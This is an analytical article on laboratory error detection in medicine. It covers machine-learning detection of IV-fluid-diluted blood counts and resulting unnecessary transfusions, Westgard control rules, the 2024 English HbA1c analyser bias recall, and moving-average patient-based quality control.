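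British hospitals reported 196 avoidable transfusions in 2025. Fifty of these followed an inaccurate result, including 17 from diluted samples, according to *Avoidable Transfusions* (Booth, Bolton-Maggs and Rosa, 2026). In one case, a surgical patient's haemoglobin came back as 6.7, and a consultant told a junior doctor to authorise two units of blood. An hour later another test gave 9.6, the patient's usual level. The junior doctor filed the result without questioning the transfusion, and a nurse noticed the discrepancy only during the second unit. Someone had taken the first sample from an arm with a running drip. If the second result was correct, about 30% of the first sample was infusion fluid.

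### A model trained on simulated dilution

There were probably only seventeen reports in a year because people rarely notice diluted samples. Maucione, McLamb and colleagues built models to search past records for these samples at the University of Utah and Washington University in St. Louis (*Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts*, 2026). The models use haemoglobin, platelet and white cell values from three consecutive blood counts, which the researchers call a trio. The middle count is the suspect one, and the other two were taken within 48 hours of it.

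No laboratory has a large collection of confirmed diluted samples, so the researchers made artificial ones. They took 278,447 trios from Utah and 945,736 from Washington University and applied the dilution formula to the middle count in a random half of them. They chose amounts of fluid that resembled those in real contamination and checked the formula by diluting patients' blood in the laboratory. Each centre's model received the three measurements, their changes, and principal components, which are combined measurements that capture the shared fall and rise.

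The researchers then tested each model on 1,000 randomly chosen real trios that experts had reviewed. AABB's *Machine Learning May Help Spot Contaminated Blood Counts* (2025) reports that the experts judged 5.3% of the Utah trios and 3.7% of the Washington University trios to be contaminated.

| | Utah | Washington University |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the precision-recall curve, simulated errors | 0.99 | 0.99 |
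| Area under the precision-recall curve, real errors | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| AUC, simulated errors | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| AUC, real errors | 0.97 | 0.96 |

A precision-recall curve plots the positive predictive value (PPV) against sensitivity as the threshold changes. The area under it is roughly the average PPV across all levels of sensitivity. Random guessing gives an area equal to the base rate, which was 0.5 in the simulated data but about 0.05 and 0.04 in the real data.

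Part of the fall from 0.99 therefore comes from the lower base rates, not from how realistic the simulation was. If the models' scores followed bell curves of equal width, and the models separated real errors as well as simulated ones, the lower base rates alone would reduce the area to about 0.90 in Utah and 0.80 at Washington University. The actual areas were well below those figures. The AUC, which doesn't depend on the base rate, also fell. The chance of ranking a contaminated trio below a clean one rose from 1% to 2.8% in Utah and from 2% to 4.3% at Washington University.

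Real patients differ from the simulation in several ways. Some receive a large infusion and later lose the extra fluid, so their counts really fall and then recover. The half of the training data labelled clean must also have included unnoticed contamination, so the models learned to pass some of the errors they were meant to find.

The experts' labels are also uncertain. Shean and colleagues report that in simulations on chemistry panels, reviewers rarely recognised contamination of about 10% and found errors obvious only above 25%. If the experts also missed mild contamination in blood counts, some of the models' apparent false flags were correct, and the models missed more errors than the test shows.

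The researchers chose a threshold that would give a PPV above 80%. The published rates imply these counts for each set of 1,000 trios:

| | Utah | Washington University |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated and flagged | 21 | 13 |
| Contaminated and passed | 32 | 24 |
| Clean and flagged | 5 | 3 |
| Clean and passed | 942 | 960 |

The PPV was 81% at both centres, but sensitivity was 40% in Utah and 35% at Washington University, so the models missed most of the contamination the experts had found. The PPV is also imprecise because the two centres together had only 42 flags, of which 34 were correct. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 90%.

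### How many transfusions were unnecessary

Maucione and colleagues next applied the models to all the blood counts from 2024. Only 38% of the counts in Utah and 46% at Washington University had both an earlier and a later result to compare. Among these, the models flagged 2,208 (2.0%) in Utah and 7,559 (2.3%) at Washington University as contaminated. The median share of infusion fluid in the flagged samples was 13% and 14%, respectively. The laboratories had reported all the flagged results without a comment.

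The 2% figure is probably too low because the models miss so many diluted samples. Correcting for their sensitivity and positive predictive value gives roughly 4 to 5%, close to what the experts found.

Chemistry panels provide some independent support. For 4,143 of the more heavily diluted counts at Washington University, staff had drawn a chemistry panel within five minutes, and a separate model found contamination in 82% of those panels. Chance fluctuations in the blood count are therefore an unlikely explanation, but a large infusion that really diluted the patient's blood could alter both tests.

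A transfusion after a diluted sample may still have been justified. The researchers called a transfusion potentially unnecessary if the model had flagged the blood count before it and haemoglobin afterwards was above 8 g/dL and higher than both earlier values. In 2024, 686 transfusions in Utah and 1,690 at Washington University met these criteria. These were 9% and 6% of the transfusions with all three haemoglobin values, or about 5% and 4% of all the transfusions the researchers had extracted.

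The models are less reliable for patients who received blood, because a transfusion also makes haemoglobin rise after a fall. The researchers tested this on another 1,000 expert-reviewed trios at each centre, in which the patient had a transfusion between the second and third counts. Specificity fell from over 99% to 92%. The PPV was only 55% in Utah and 53% at Washington University, even though contamination was two to three times as common as in the random samples.

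To validate the three criteria, experts reviewed transfusions labelled potentially unnecessary. The researchers report that the experts agreed with the label in 158 of 165 cases, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 96%. But 165 is exactly the number of correct contamination flags that the published rates imply for these two sets, so the calculation seems to leave out about 140 false flags. The second and third criteria would remove some of those. If they removed none, the PPV would be 158 out of 305, or 52%.

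The overall estimate may still be about right. AABB reports that the experts, working without the model, judged 8.1% of the transfusions in Utah and 7.6% at Washington University potentially unnecessary. False flags and missed errors may roughly cancel out in the total, but a hospital can't assume that any particular flagged transfusion was a mistake.

Maucione and colleagues cite a price of about $210 per unit, so 2,376 unnecessary units would cost about $500,000. Reactions follow 0.1 to 0.2% of red cell transfusions, so one would expect two to five among these patients.

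### Auditing a decision and stopping one

The model needs the next blood count, which usually arrives after the doctor has decided whether to transfuse. A real-time version would lack that count, which is a serious loss because the rise in haemoglobin from the suspect sample to the next was among the model's most influential inputs. It would have to rely much more on a fall in all three measurements, which bleeding also causes.

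A hospital can still use the model to audit past decisions. It could find the wards where staff most often dilute samples, train those staff, and measure whether contamination falls. Stopping a transfusion in time requires a different model and probably a higher PPV, since a false hold could keep blood from a bleeding patient. Maucione made the same point about the PPV in HCPLive's *Blending Education, Machine Learning to Detect IV Fluid Contaminated CBCs*, and called educating staff the more immediate solution.

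Real-time detection has gone further for chemistry panels, because infusion fluids contain some of the substances that these panels measure. Each result moves towards the concentration in the fluid:

measured value = (1 − f) × true value + f × concentration in the fluid

The table applies this formula to an invented patient, using the compositions that Shean and colleagues list and assuming that fluid makes up 14% of the liquid the instrument measures. All values are in millimoles per litre.

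| | True value | With saline | With lactated Ringer's | With 5% dextrose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 140 | 142 | 139 | 120 |
| Chloride | 104 | 111 | 105 | 89 |
| Potassium | 4.0 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Calcium | 2.30 | 1.98 | 2.17 | 1.98 |
| Glucose | 5.5 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 44 |

Dextrose, a form of glucose, is easy to spot. Saline produces a recognisable combination of high chloride and low calcium. Lactated Ringer's solution resembles blood plasma so closely that all five results stay normal, although substances it lacks, such as creatinine and protein, fall by 14%.

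Simple rules can find severe contamination with few false flags. Shean and colleagues describe a set of rules by Newbigging and colleagues that check for the pattern each fluid leaves in the results. In six months of use at a large hospital, 92% of the samples they flagged were contaminated, but they flagged only 3 to 7 samples in 10,000 and probably miss milder cases. Another group's rule flags a sample when more than 60% of 11 substances have fallen by over 20% since the previous sample. It detected 64% of contaminated samples and wrongly flagged about 5% of uncontaminated ones. If 1% of samples were contaminated, only 11% of the samples it flagged would be contaminated.

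Machine-learning models can detect milder contamination. *Prospective and External Validation of an Ensemble Learning Approach* (2025) describes a method that combines several models, some of them specific to one fluid, and needs no later sample. At the hospital where the researchers developed it, sensitivity was 85.8% and specificity 99.3%. On data from another institution, sensitivity was 100% and specificity 98.0%.

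The paper's abstract gives no PPV, but the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) allows an estimate. This score combines correct and incorrect decisions of both kinds, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for guessing. It was 0.747 at the first hospital and 0.387 at the second. When a model misses no errors, as at the second, the formula reduces to

MCC = √(PPV × specificity)

so the PPV was 0.387² / 0.980, or about 15%. A similar calculation gives about 66% for the first hospital. The model flagged clean samples more often at the second institution, and contamination was rarer there, at an implied rate of about 0.4% instead of 1.5%.

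Shean and colleagues report that researchers also ran the combined model on new chemistry panels for a year, alongside the laboratory's usual checks. The model flagged 2.5% of the panels as possibly contaminated, while the laboratory's delta checks and manual reviews identified 0.1%. Nobody knows how many of the extra flags were correct, because there is no definitive test for mild contamination. For dextrose contamination, however, Maucione and colleagues suggest measuring glucose in the suspect tube.

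These results do not apply directly to blood counts. But staff often draw the chemistry and blood count tubes together, so a laboratory could hold a low haemoglobin result when the chemistry panel from the same draw looks diluted. The 82% agreement at Washington University makes this worth trying.

### A second sample before transfusion

Hospitals can also take a second sample before giving blood, which requires no model. Booth and colleagues recommend this when a result doesn't fit the patient's condition and the transfusion isn't urgent.

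If about 8% of transfusions are unnecessary because of dilution, repeating the blood count before every transfusion would take 12 or 13 extra samples to prevent one unnecessary transfusion. If each transfusion uses one $210 unit, the blood saved would pay for the repeats as long as each cost less than about $17. Including staff time and transfusion reactions would raise that break-even cost. A hospital could instead repeat the count only when platelets and white cells have fallen along with haemoglobin. That would take fewer samples, but its sensitivity is unknown.

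The calculation assumes that the second sample is accurate. Experts found contamination in about 12% of the samples taken before transfusions, so if errors were independent, both samples would be contaminated only 1.4% of the time. The errors won't be independent if the same nurse draws both samples from the same catheter. The nurse should draw the repeat sample from the other arm, or at least pause the infusion and discard the first blood drawn.

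A quick bedside test is a poor substitute for a laboratory measurement. *Red Blood Cell Transfusion in the Emergency Department* compared a bedside device with the laboratory in 253 patients and found that most differences in haemoglobin were between −2.7 and +2.4 g/dL. The error in the opening example was only 1.1 g/dL, so a bedside test could miss it. Bedside measurements can also lead to unnecessary transfusions. Seven of the British cases in 2025 began with an inaccurate result from a blood gas machine.

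Repeating the count can also harm the patient. The physicians' organisation AAFP publishes advice that unnecessary blood draws in newborns and children lower haemoglobin and may trigger a transfusion. A bleeding patient may not be able to wait for the result. Maucione and colleagues found that transfusions given around surgery or for active bleeding were less likely to be unnecessary, so exempting urgent cases would probably lose little of the benefit.

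A repeat test helps only if staff hold the transfusion until they have read the result. In a case from an early report by SHOT, the British transfusion-safety scheme, a junior doctor took blood from an 88-year-old woman's drip arm, got a haemoglobin of 6 and ordered four units. A more senior doctor doubted the result and asked for a second sample, which gave 12. But the second sample was labelled with a different hospital number, so the laboratory did not notice the discrepancy, and nobody phoned the ward. The doctor on the next shift didn't know about the second sample. The patient received all four units, and her haemoglobin rose to 18.

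Under a British quality standard quoted in NHSBT's *2025 NICE QS138 audit report* (2025), staff should reassess the patient and check haemoglobin after each unit, unless the patient is bleeding or has regular transfusions. A check after the first of this woman's four units could have spared her the other three.

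## A diabetes analyser that read too high

The errors in the last three sections each spoiled a single tube of blood, but an analyser that reads slightly too high affects every tube it tests. Checks on single results usually miss this. In 2024, analysers in several English hospitals gave slightly high results for HbA1c, the main blood test for type 2 diabetes, and the health service had to ask tens of thousands of people to repeat it.

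### Control samples and the Levey-Jennings chart

Laboratories guard against such errors with control samples, whose values they already know. A laboratory buys a large batch of control material, often made from blood. Staff measure it about 20 times while the analyser is working well and calculate the mean and standard deviation (SD) of the results. They then measure it at least once a day and plot each value on a Levey-Jennings chart, which has time along the bottom and horizontal lines at the mean and at 1, 2 and 3 SD on either side. Most laboratories use two controls, one at a normal level and one at a high level, because an analyser can be accurate at one and wrong at the other.

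A run is one round of control measurements and the patients' samples that depend on it. If a control fails, staff should hold the patients' results, find the fault and remeasure the samples tested since the last good control.

The limits are hard to choose. When the analyser is working properly, about 95.45% of control values fall within 2 SD of the mean. With two controls, the chance that at least one falls outside is 1 − 0.9545², or 8.9%. A laboratory that rejected every such run would stop a working analyser about once in 11 runs. If the analyser performs 20 tests, at least one would give a false alarm on 84% of days, assuming one run a day and independent errors. With limits at 3 SD, the false-alarm rate for a single test falls to 1 − 0.9973², or 0.5%.

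Frequent false alarms also encourage staff to repeat a failed control until it passes, a habit Westgard QC complained about. Suppose an analyser has shifted by 2 SD. Testing a pair of controls with limits at 2 SD detects the shift 75% of the time. But if staff repeat a failed pair up to twice and accept any pass, they will accept the faulty analyser 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³). Limits at 3 SD cause few false alarms, but detect the same shift in only 29% of runs.

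### The Westgard rules

In 1981 James Westgard and colleagues proposed using several rules together. Each rule detects a pattern that rarely occurs by chance but often accompanies a particular kind of fault. The first part of a rule's name is usually the number of control values involved, and the second part is the limit.

| Rule | Pattern in the control values | Chance of the pattern in a working analyser |
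|---|---|---|
| 1-2s | One value more than 2 SD from the mean | 8.9% |
| 1-3s | One value more than 3 SD from the mean | 0.5% |
| 2-2s | Two in a row more than 2 SD from the mean, on the same side | 0.1% |
| R-4s | One value more than 2 SD above the mean and the other more than 2 SD below | 0.1% |
| 4-1s | Four in a row more than 1 SD from the mean, on the same side | 0.1% |
| 10x | Ten in a row on the same side of the mean | 0.2% |

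The first four percentages are for one run with two controls, and the last two are for any given set of four or ten values. In the original scheme, breaking the 1-2s rule was only a warning. Staff then applied the other rules and rejected the run if it broke any of them. R-4s detects an increase in random error, because a shift would move both controls in the same direction. The 2-2s, 4-1s and 10x rules detect shifts, and 1-3s can detect either.

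The next table gives the chance of detecting shifts of different sizes, assuming each shift moves both controls by the same number of standard deviations. The first three percentage columns are for a single run. The 4-1s rule needs two runs and the 10x rule needs five.

| Shift | 1-2s | 1-3s | 1-3s, 2-2s and R-4s together | 4-1s | 10x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 8.9% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
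| 1 SD | 29% | 5% | 6% | 6% | 18% |
| 2 SD | 75% | 29% | 41% | 50% | 79% |
| 3 SD | 97% | 75% | 87% | 91% | 99% |

Adding the 2-2s and R-4s rules to the 1-3s rule raises the chance of detecting a 2 SD shift from 29% to 41%, and raises the false alarm rate by only 0.2 percentage points. Even with those three rules, a laboratory would need about 16 runs on average to detect a 1 SD shift. The 4-1s and 10x rules detect it sooner by using results from earlier runs.

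### External quality assessment

A control chart shows only whether the analyser has changed since staff set the target. If the analyser was already reading too high then, the chart will show no problem. External quality assessment (EQA) is meant to reveal such errors. An outside organisation sends identical samples to many laboratories without disclosing the values. The laboratories measure the samples as they would a patient's blood and return the results for comparison.

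The usefulness of EQA depends on what the results are compared with. HbA1c is the share of haemoglobin with glucose attached, and reflects a person's average blood sugar over the past two or three months. British laboratories report it in millimoles per mole (mmol/mol). A result of 48 or more indicates diabetes, and 42 to 47 indicates prediabetes. Suppose an EQA sample has a true value of 48, and every laboratory with one make of analyser reports about 51. Comparing these results with the true value would show that they are about 3 mmol/mol too high, but comparing them with the average for that make would miss the error because the average is too high by the same amount.

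The British organiser Weqas uses true values from reference methods and includes samples at the diagnostic threshold, according to EPTIS, a database of such schemes. An American survey that Rohlfing (2026) describes also uses reference methods, but it sends out samples only three times a year, so a bias could last about four months before the next samples arrived. The survey's accreditation limit is ±6%. At the threshold for diabetes, this is about 4 mmol/mol in British units, so an analyser could report 48 for someone whose true value was 44 and still be within the limit.

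### The warnings about the Premier Hb9210

The analyser in the English incident was the Premier Hb9210, made by Trinity Biotech and distributed in Britain by Menarini. In April 2024 the regulator, MHRA, received the first report that the analyser's results were too high, according to MHRA's *Trinity Biotech Premier Hb9210™ HbA1c Analyser* (2025). NHS hospital trusts and EQA organisers reported disagreement between analysers, calibration problems, high EQA results and trends in patients' results.

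The trust that runs Luton and Dunstable Hospital was the first to announce a large recall. In September 2024 it said that about 11,000 people would need another test (BBC, *Thousands to be re-tested in diabetes results error*). It described an "intermittent issue" on certain dates in April and July. The trust told the BBC that it had first heard of concerns in the week of 15 July (*Patient's shock at diabetes test result error*).

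*Mass Diabetes Diagnoses in the UK* (Freeman, 2026) summarises three safety notices that Trinity Biotech sent its customers that autumn. In the first, on 30 September, the company reported eight complaints and said it was investigating the calibrators and carryover between samples as possible causes. It advised laboratories to test controls at the start and end of each run and after every 50th sample, which limits how many patients' results a fault can affect before a control reveals it. The company did not expect serious harm, because HbA1c is not the only test doctors use to monitor glucose.

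In its second notice, on 7 October, the company reported that the samples it had kept from unexpired calibrator lots had all passed testing. In the third, on 25 October, it attributed the problem to a combination of causes, including variation between calibrator lots and a guide for the sampling needle that promoted carryover. It told laboratories to remove the guide. In November the company issued a new calibrator.

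By then seven laboratories had complained, according to the health-service magazine HSJ. Several trusts told the magazine they did not need to retest anyone. South Tees Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust said its quality control made retesting unnecessary, and Norfolk and Norwich had found no clinically significant changes. Both later changed their position. South Tees has told patients that results from 1 July to 22 November 2024 may have been slightly too high. Norfolk and Norwich's *Important Information* says the trust is working out how many people may have received an incorrect diagnosis from June 2024 onwards.

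The MHRA published its own notice on 22 July 2025, fifteen months after the first report. It said doctors had wrongly diagnosed some patients with diabetes or prediabetes, and that the bias might still be occurring in some laboratories. It asked healthcare professionals to consider retesting people diagnosed since April 2024. That September, the BBC's *Error leaves 55,000 diabetes patients needing new tests* reported on an investigation that found at least 55,000 people in England would need further tests. NHS England confirmed that 16 trusts used the analyser but declined to name them all, so HSJ (2025) identified them from accreditation certificates.

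### Why each result looked normal

A small bias can change many diagnoses without producing any unusual results. Suppose 1,000 people without a previous diagnosis take the test, and their true values follow a bell curve with a mean of 38 mmol/mol and a standard deviation of 5. About 23 of them will be at or above 48, the threshold for diabetes. An analyser that reads 2 too high will put about 55 there, so 32 people will wrongly appear to have diabetes. Their true values are 46 or 47, but the laboratory reports 48 or 49, which are very common results.

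A limit check would pass all of these results, and so would a delta check unless its limits were too tight to be practical. *Within-individual variation of HbA1c measurements in primary care* estimates that about a quarter of British patients with a first result between 48 and 53 will have a second one 5.5 lower by chance. A rule that flagged changes of 2 would therefore hold back a large share of correct results.

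Repeating the test did not help if the second sample went through the same analyser. English guidelines require two high results before a doctor diagnoses diabetes in someone without symptoms. A second test protects against random variation, and the simulations in *Impact of analytical and biological variations on classification of diabetes* show that averaging repeated results makes classification more consistent. But if the analyser reads 2 too high both times, the average is also 2 too high.

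The manufacturer said the analyser was for monitoring people who already had diabetes. Laboratories also used it for diagnosis, and the company has since agreed to add this use to its instructions. A bias of 2 hardly matters when a doctor is following a patient whose HbA1c has fallen from 80 to 65, but it matters a great deal when the doctor is deciding whether someone with a result of 47 has diabetes. The company may have played down the harm in its first notice because it had monitoring in mind.

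### Calibrators, carryover and maintenance

An analyser converts its raw signal into a concentration by measuring a calibrator, a material to which the manufacturer has assigned a value. If the assigned value is too high, every patient's result will be too. According to Freeman's summary, all the lots met Trinity Biotech's specifications, but earlier lots tended towards the lower limit and recent ones towards the upper limit.

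The change from one lot to the next can therefore be too large even when both lots are within tolerance. If the tolerance were ±2 mmol/mol, a laboratory might move from a lot that was 1.5 too low to one that was 1.5 too high. Both lots would pass, but every patient's result would rise by 3 mmol/mol. The company was checking each lot against fixed limits, as in a limit check, but the problem was a trend across lots. A control chart of the assigned values could have revealed the trend, and in the third notice the company promised better statistical control of how it set those values.

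Carryover occurs when a trace of one patient's blood remains in the analyser and mixes with the next sample. It is a less convincing explanation for results that were mostly too high, because a sample that follows a lower one should read too low, but it could explain why two analysers in the same hospital disagreed and why the fault seemed to come and go. Maintenance may also explain differences between laboratories. The manufacturer wanted a service every six months or 15,000 samples, and said some laboratories might notice the calibrator change when their analyser was not in the best condition.

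The calibrators probably caused much of the problem. County Durham and Darlington NHS Foundation Trust attributes it to calibration. The affected dates it gives match those from South Tees and end in the month the new calibrator arrived. But the calibrators cannot easily explain all of it, because MHRA still suspected a bias in some laboratories eight months after the replacement.

Control samples should have revealed this kind of shift quickly, and in some laboratories they did. If the SD of a control is 1 mmol/mol and the analyser starts to read 2 mmol/mol too high, the 1-3s, 2-2s and R-4s rules together have a 41% chance of detecting the fault in each run, so a laboratory with daily runs would usually notice within a few days.

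That assumes staff drew the chart correctly. If they had used an SD of 2, perhaps by copying a range from the manufacturer instead of measuring their own, the same three rules would detect the shift in fewer than one run in 1,000. The 10x rule would still detect the shift because it uses only the mean, but it too would fail if staff recalculated the mean after changing the calibrator. Laboratory specialists who reviewed the incident found that laboratories varied widely in how they set targets and limits for their controls. In *PFLM Response to HbA1c bias review* (Westgard QC, 2026), they also report that some laboratories had judged their HbA1c results against the average for their own make of analyser instead of the international reference standard.

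Relying on controls from the analyser's manufacturer is another weakness. If the company assigns values to controls and calibrators by the same process, an error in that process can affect both, and the controls will stay on target while patients' results rise. Freeman names the lack of independent controls as a possible contributing cause, and MHRA now advises laboratories to use them.

### Retested and misdiagnosed

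The BBC's figure of 55,000 was for people who needed another test, but some accounts treat it as the number of wrong diagnoses. Freeman's article, for example, gives an estimate of 50,000 to 55,000 misdiagnoses. Marrington, Freedman and colleagues (2026) write in *Clinical quality in UK laboratory medicine* that over 55,000 patients had to be recalled and that "many" had their diagnosis changed.

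The best published figures come from Luton. The hospital invited more than 11,000 people for retesting, and about 75% (roughly 8,300) eventually came. In 45% of cases, the new result differed from the first by more than the method's tolerance. The diagnosis changed from diabetes to prediabetes for 21% of patients, and from prediabetes to normal for another 21%. If both 21% figures are shares of everyone retested, about 3,500 diagnoses changed.

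Even that number is not a count of the analyser's mistakes. The hospital recalled people because their first result was high, and some of those results were high by chance, as would happen even with a perfect analyser. The one-in-four estimate from primary care suggests this effect is large. Other people may have lost weight or started treatment between the two tests. The BBC describes a woman from Hull who took the maximum dose of metformin, a drug that lowers blood sugar, and assumed it explained her normal second result. Doctors later told her that the first result might have been wrong.

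Counts of new diagnoses across the country avoid this problem, because chance variation affects every year alike. NHS England told the BBC that diagnoses of type 2 diabetes rose by 10,000 in 2024, 4% more than expected. It also said the fault affected fewer than 10% of laboratories. If those laboratories did a tenth of the testing and caused the whole excess, their patients received about 40% more diagnoses than expected.

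Freeman reports that a later analysis of NHS records supports this explanation, having found an unexpected spike in diagnoses of diabetes and prediabetes around July and August 2024. When analysts grouped the trusts by instrument, the spike was associated with Trinity Biotech's analyser and not with the other common type, made by Tosoh. A screening campaign or a real rise in diabetes would not normally depend on which analyser the local hospital used. In July 2026, NHS England's National Diabetes Audit published a more formal comparison. It compares monthly diagnoses with those from the same month a year earlier, both at general practices that used affected laboratories and at a control group of other practices.

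Estimates of the harm also differ. In late 2024 the Luton trust had identified fewer than five cases of harm, all of which it considered low. NHS England also described the clinical risk as low. The woman from Hull had stomach trouble and dizziness during the four months she took metformin, and needed time off work. Freeman mentions higher insurance premiums and possible driving restrictions, and thinks the lack of a clear definition of "patient harm" contributed to the problem.

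### Who could stop the testing

By the summer of 2024, control charts and EQA results had revealed the bias in some laboratories, but many of them continued testing. One possible cause Freeman lists is that no one is clearly responsible for stopping a test after a laboratory has reported an error to the manufacturer.

Laboratories could decide for themselves to stop using an analyser. The IBMS, the professional body for biomedical scientists, says in *Scientists lead response to HbA1c errors* (2025) that its members act decisively by removing suspect systems from service. HCA, a private provider, had stopped using its analysers by late 2024. But the east London trust BHRUT was still using the Premier Hb9210 in August 2025, sixteen months after the first report to the regulator. The IBMS is right that skilled staff found the fault, but its account makes the response sound faster than it was.

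A laboratory without a second analyser cannot easily stop testing. Marrington, Sinclair and MacKenzie (2026) point out in *The missing piece* that laboratories often depend on a single manufacturer and may have to keep using a poor method. Stopping completely would also have delayed results for people with known diabetes, for whom a slightly high reading was still useful.

A partial stop would have avoided most of that harm. BHRUT (2025) wrote to general practitioners telling them not to diagnose diabetes from the analyser's result alone, but to keep using it for monitoring. For diagnosis, they could measure fasting glucose instead or wait for the new analyser, which the trust expected in September or October. This was a sensible compromise, and laboratories could have adopted it in autumn 2024, when the manufacturer's notices warned them of a possible bias.

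The manufacturer had little reason to tell laboratories to stop using the analyser, since it had concluded in its October notice that the system was operating "within specification" when laboratories followed the instructions. In its own notice, MHRA asked laboratories to monitor their analysers with independent controls and consider corrective action, but did not tell them to stop using the analysers. MHRA also had less evidence than it might have had, because very few laboratories report problems with diagnostic tests through its Yellow Card scheme.

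EQA organisers can tell a laboratory that its results are poor, but the laboratory decides what to do next. Expert panels at the Royal College of Pathologists used to review such problems nationally, but in November 2025 the College announced that it would pause the panels from January 2026 because nobody had agreed to fund them (Royal College of Pathologists, 2025). The specialists who reviewed the HbA1c incident say money is now available to restore this oversight. In LabMed's *Ensuring robust assay performance in laboratory medicine*, three professional bodies also see a case for exploring a compulsory national procedure for faulty tests.

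Software can stop an analyser without waiting for anyone to decide. A 2021 recall notice from the American regulator, the FDA, describes an HbA1c analyser for which Trinity Biotech supplied the controls. When a control was out of range, the analyser stopped testing and cancelled the associated patients' results. The fault was in the control material, whose measured value had risen above the limit after three months, so the stops delayed patients' results unnecessarily. An automatic stop depends on a reliable control and suitable limits, and this one would not have reacted to a bias that left the controls within range.

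The reviewers say that tracking the average of patients' results would have revealed the bias months earlier, but very few laboratories were doing this.

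## Monitoring the running average of patient results

In 1965, Hoffmann and Waid proposed tracking the average of patients' results. In their method, the "average of normals", a laboratory averages the results that lie roughly within the normal range and plots the averages on a control chart.

Paxton (2020) reports that blood-count laboratories have widely used running averages of patient results since about 1980, partly because they lacked stable control material. Chemistry laboratories had good control material, and computers that could do the calculations in real time were too expensive until about 2010.

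The original method compares one batch of results with the next. A moving average updates with every result, as the newest enters the window and the oldest leaves:

moving average = (sum of the last N results) / N

A moving median takes the middle value of the window instead, so one extreme result hardly affects it. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) has no fixed window. It gives the newest result a weight λ and lets the influence of older ones fade:

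new average = (1 − λ) × previous average + λ × newest result

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of the Clinical Laboratory Quality Control Performance*, set λ = 2/(N + 1), which makes the EWMA vary about as much as a simple average of N results. With N = 30, the newest result counts for 6.5% of the average and the one before it for 6.0%.

### Choosing the settings

A laboratory has to choose which results to include, how to average them and where to put the control limits. Laboratories used to choose these settings by trial and error, as van Rossum explains in *Ten-Month Evaluation of the Routine Application of Patient Moving Average*. Software can now add artificial errors to a laboratory's past results and measure how long each of many settings takes to detect them.

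Extreme results can hide a small shift in the average, so laboratories often leave them out. *A Two-Tier Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control Program* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports creatinine results from 124 departments of a Beijing hospital. The standard deviation was 32 µmol/L, but the middle half of the results lay between 58 and 83 µmol/L. A bell curve with the same middle half would have a standard deviation of only 18 µmol/L, so a few very high results cause much of the spread.

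But a program that discards extreme results can miss a very large fault. Suppose it discards any sodium result above 160 mmol/L and the analyser starts to read 20% too high. A normal sodium of 140 becomes 168, so the program discards nearly every result and the average barely moves. Wei and colleagues avoided this by replacing any creatinine above 142.4 with 142.4, so that high results still pulled the average up.

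Control limits can be a fixed number of standard deviations from the mean, as on a Levey-Jennings chart. Or a laboratory can calculate the running averages for several months of past results and set the limits so that few or none of those averages fall outside. This keeps the number of alarms manageable, but if the analyser had an unnoticed fault in those months, the limits will be too wide.

### Results affected before detection

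The usual measure of speed is the number of patient results affected before detection, counted from the start of a fault to the first alarm. Loh, Bietenbeck and colleagues, in *Recommendation for performance verification of patient-based real-time quality control*, show how to estimate it. They calculated a running average of 1,000 consecutive sodium results, using a window of 20. With no error added, 7 averages fell outside the limits, a false-alarm rate of 0.7%. They then added 3 mmol/L to every result from a chosen point on, and the average crossed the upper limit after 10 results. Detection took 11 results when the error started 20 results later, and 7 when they subtracted 3 mmol/L instead of adding it. A laboratory repeats this from many starting points and takes the mean or median.

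A simple formula shows what determines the number. If patients' results have a standard deviation s and are independent, the average of N results has a standard deviation of s/√N. Limits at 3 standard deviations therefore lie 3s/√N from the mean. A fault that adds b to every result moves the average by b once the window is full of faulty results. The expected shift reaches the limit when b = 3s/√N, or

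N = (3s/b)²

At that point each new average has a 50% chance of being outside the limit. The first alarm may come somewhat earlier or later.

Suppose, as before, that HbA1c in people without a diagnosis of diabetes has a standard deviation of 5 mmol/mol, and that an analyser reads 2 mmol/mol too high. The window must contain (3 × 5/2)², or about 56, results. A laboratory also tests people known to have diabetes, whose values vary much more. If including them raises the overall standard deviation to 15 mmol/mol, the window must contain about 506 results. The creatinine rows in the table use the spread that Wei and colleagues measured and the two errors they simulated.

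| Test, spread and error | Limits at 2 SD (4.6% false alarms) | Limits at 3 SD (0.27%) | Limits at 3.29 SD (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HbA1c, s = 5, b = 2 | 25 | 56 | 68 |
| HbA1c, s = 15, b = 2 | 225 | 506 | 609 |
| Creatinine, s = 32, b = 10.56 | 37 | 83 | 99 |
| Creatinine, s = 32, b = 5.28 | 147 | 331 | 398 |

Cutting the false-alarm rate from 4.6% to 0.1% requires averaging 2.7 times as many results, and detecting an error half as large requires four times as many. The false-alarm rates are shares of all averages. Because neighbouring windows overlap, averages outside the limits tend to cluster, so staff would see fewer separate alarms.

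A laboratory that ran 100 HbA1c tests a day would need about five days to collect 506 results. Five days is slow compared with well-chosen Westgard rules, but the English laboratories that used the faulty analysers reported high results for months. The running average would have helped a laboratory only if it had set the limits before the fault began.

Large windows are also slow to reveal large faults. If HbA1c results were suddenly 20 too high, an average of 506 results would cross its limit after about 51 faulty results, because the other 455 in the window would still be correct. An average of 25 results would cross its much wider limit after 12. A laboratory could run both, but it would get more false alarms.

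In real tests, errors in one direction are often harder to detect than errors in the other, although the formula treats both alike. *Optimizing moving average control procedures for small-volume laboratories* gives simulated figures for a laboratory with about 121 creatinine results a day. The selected method detected a 15% fall after a median of 20 results, but a 15% rise took a median of 86 and in the worst case 360, or about three days of results. Creatinine has a long tail of high values, so the average sometimes rises a good deal by chance, and the upper limit has to be set high enough to allow for this.

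Detection can also take much longer than the median. In the simulations that van Rossum describes in *What steps are necessary to implement patient moving average for real-time QC*, a 10% increase in calcium was detected within 14 results half of the time, using a window of 25. The laboratory needed 33 results to be 97.5% sure of detecting it.

Some laboratories keep the affected results from reaching doctors. Paxton describes how LabCorp, a large American laboratory company, holds results until a block, typically of 50, has passed its rules. LabCorp's director of quality control said this had cut its use of control material by 75 to 80% and its repeat testing by about half. Holding results protects patients only from faults that shift the block's average enough to break the rules. With an HbA1c spread of 5 and limits at 3 standard deviations, more than half of the blocks would still pass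 with a bias of 2.

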